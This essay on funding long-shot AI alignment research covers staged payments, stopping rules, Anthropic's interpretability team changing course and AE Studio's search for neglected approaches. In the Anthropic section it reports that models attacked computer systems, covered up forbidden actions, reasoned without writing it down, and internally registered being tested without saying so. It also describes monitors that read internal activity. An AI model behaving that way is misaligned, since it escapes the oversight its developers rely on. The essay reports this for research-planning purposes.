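A project that misses its aim may still help others. Shimi (2022), in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, wrote that he wouldn't bet on any existing alignment proposal but thought the field was making progress anyway. He argued that science often advances through ideas that are wrong or incomplete. Copernicus's model of the solar system, for example, at first predicted observations less accurately than the model it replaced. Shimi also thought that studying a problem from one angle brings diminishing returns, so a field needs researchers with different approaches more than it needs ten copies of its best researcher.

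Lessons from failure could add a great deal to a project's value. If a failed project has a 10% chance of saving a better one a year's work, that may be worth more than its own tiny chance of success. But nearly any failure can look instructive to the people who ran the project. A funder can ask the team to write down beforehand what failure would show, then check afterwards whether anyone outside the project changed their plans because of it. A finding like "this method doesn't work on models above a certain size" can save another team time, while "the problem is harder than we thought" probably won't.

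### When to stop

Paying in stages can make a long shot much cheaper. Suppose a $1 million project has a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference. The first year costs $200,000 and ends with a test that the project must pass to succeed. It has a 20% chance of passing. A funder who stops if the project fails the test will spend $200,000, plus another $800,000 one time in five, for an average of $360,000. The chance of success is unchanged, so each dollar does almost three times as much good on average.

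The saving depends on how good the test is. If it wrongly stopped a quarter of the projects that would have succeeded, each dollar would still do about twice as much good as without a test. If it stopped nine out of ten of them, the funder would do better to pay for the whole project without testing. Unusual ideas are at particular risk of being wrongly stopped because they often look bad at first, and the biologists' results suggest that strict early deadlines may discourage the best work. An early test should check whether the team has learned what it needed to learn, not whether it has produced something useful.

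A Google DeepMind team aims to limit open-ended research to two weeks, though it says the right period varies. If researchers haven't found a practical task to check their ideas against by then, they should move on. Two weeks is far too short for many projects, but people find it much easier to stop at a date they chose beforehand than to decide midway that they have worked on something long enough.

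### How low odds can protect bad work

Someone who proposes a long shot can answer almost any criticism by saying that it was always likely to fail. Missed deadlines, a lack of results and a lack of interest from other researchers are all consistent with that, but they are equally consistent with the project never having had a chance. Hits-based giving can make the problem worse, because a funder who expects the best ideas to look strange and lack evidence may come to treat those traits as good signs.

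Low odds of success excuse a project only for failing to achieve its final outcome. If a team gave itself a 70% chance of finishing a prototype by June, a one-in-a-million chance of saving the world doesn't explain why there is no prototype in December. Low odds also don't excuse careless experiments or a refusal to consider how the project might do harm. A funder should be particularly suspicious when all of a project's uncertainty seems to lie in steps that nobody can check, because the people running it will never have to admit that they were wrong.

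Some projects have no early milestone that they are likely to reach. The case for such a project rests entirely on the argument for why it might work, so the funder should ask people who doubt that argument to examine it. The project can still be worth funding, but its supporters will have less to show if they ask for more money later.

### Anthropic's interpretability team changes course

Anthropic's interpretability team has recently moved away from a long-odds programme. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explained that the team had historically tried to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts people can interpret and describing how those parts interact. Over the past year it has turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

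Several developments led to the change. Developers have mostly watched for misbehaviour by reading what a model writes, including its written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems without written reasoning. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside them at the time. The team also hopes to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour.

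Researchers at Anthropic have made progress on translating a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another model's internal activity in words and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have kept much of the information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity indicated a belief that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings by other methods. Lindsey writes that the worry about reasoning that models don't write down makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate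 and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity directly.

The change doesn't show that the original programme was a bad bet. Nobody had promised a complete explanation by 2026, and the years of work gave the team skills and tools that it now uses. The main difference is that the alternatives have become more valuable. A method that helps within 18 months is worth more if dangerous systems may arrive soon, and researchers can now test it on models that misbehave.

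### The case for continuing

Complete understanding would still be extremely valuable. The research overview *Reverse engineering* describes the aim as understanding a model's mechanisms well enough to predict what it would do in new situations, safely change its goals and audit it with high confidence. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier called it a "tantalizing possibility" that researchers might understand AI systems before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful.

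New evidence may also have improved the odds. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, argues that he and other researchers gave up too early on studying individual neurons. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and the usual explanation was that networks squeeze unrelated concepts together when they run out of space. Cammarata now blames poor tools and flaws in the design of early networks. Ordinary improvements to the design of one well-known image model, with no change in its size or training data, raised the share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret from almost none to 99–100%.

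In a preliminary audit of a large language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of the neuron responses have one main function and only 2–4% remain unexplained. He presents all this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one function. Even if we knew what each neuron responds to, we would still have much to learn about how billions of them together produce a decision. Still, a funder who gave up on the programme because networks seemed hopelessly tangled should reconsider.

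Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year before Anthropic's announcement. One critic objected that the most important discoveries rarely come from people who plan for a practical payoff. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before they developed them. Another researcher replied that the vast majority of progress comes from less ambitious steps, and that such steps could greatly reduce the danger from AI. Both may be right about the history, but a funder needs to know how much the next researcher would add to each kind of work.

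A hypothetical example shows why a mixture of projects may be best. Suppose 100 researchers have a 4% chance of reaching complete understanding in time, 50 would have a 3% chance, and success would lower the probability of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Moving 50 of them to monitoring would lose 0.1 points of expected reduction, so they should move if their monitoring work would lower the probability by 0.2 points. Moving the other 50 would lose another 0.3 points and might gain only 0.1, because the first group would already have built the most useful monitors. It can therefore be right for one team to leave a programme while others continue it. Google DeepMind similarly calls complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't think work on it should stop.

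AI companies also have their own reasons to pay for tools that catch misbehaviour in their products, so independent funders may add more by supporting slower work. That depends on whether anyone else would fund it. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research while the company discussed buying or working with Goodfire. If OpenAI paid for the research, a donor's money would make less difference.

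### AE Studio's search for neglected approaches

AE Studio, a software consultancy with about 150 staff, used its profits to develop brain–computer interfaces, which connect a person's brain directly to a machine. Because powerful AI might arrive soon, it then widened its search to include neglected ways to solve alignment. The company thinks researchers have explored only a small part of the possible approaches and may have settled on some that can't be improved much further. It looks for ideas that have a reasonable chance of helping, that few others have tried, and that its staff could act on.

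AE Studio's argument is a version of the calculation for a thousand long shots. If 100 neglected approaches each have an independent 1% chance of being crucial to progress, the chance that at least one is crucial is 63%. With 1,000 approaches, it is over 99%. AE Studio calls this a highly simplified model and assumes independence only for simplicity.

The assumption makes a large difference. If neglected approaches can matter only in the 20% of cases where alignment is solvable in the time available, and each then has a 5% chance of being crucial, there is about a 20% chance that at least one of 100 is crucial. One company also can't try 100 approaches. AE Studio listed ten, and by the company's own assumptions there would be about a 10% chance that at least one of those is crucial. Three of the ten depend on better brain–computer interfaces, so a delay in that technology could cause all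 three to fail.

The ten ideas also include studying how the brain produces empathy, building AI systems whose safety people can prove mathematically, and persuading governments to pay for alignment research. AE Studio calls them first guesses and accepts that many may be mistaken. It also recognizes that some could backfire, since technology that makes people more capable would help bad actors too. It says a plan isn't viable without a convincing way to avoid such harm.

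Small, cheap trials suit a search like this. If testing an idea costs $50,000 and one in 20 ideas then receives another $1 million in funding, a funder can test 100 ideas for about $10 million. Funding all 100 in full would cost $105 million. Anthropic's team had years of results to guide its choice, but most neglected ideas have none, so the first trials should mainly aim to find out which ideas deserve a second trial.
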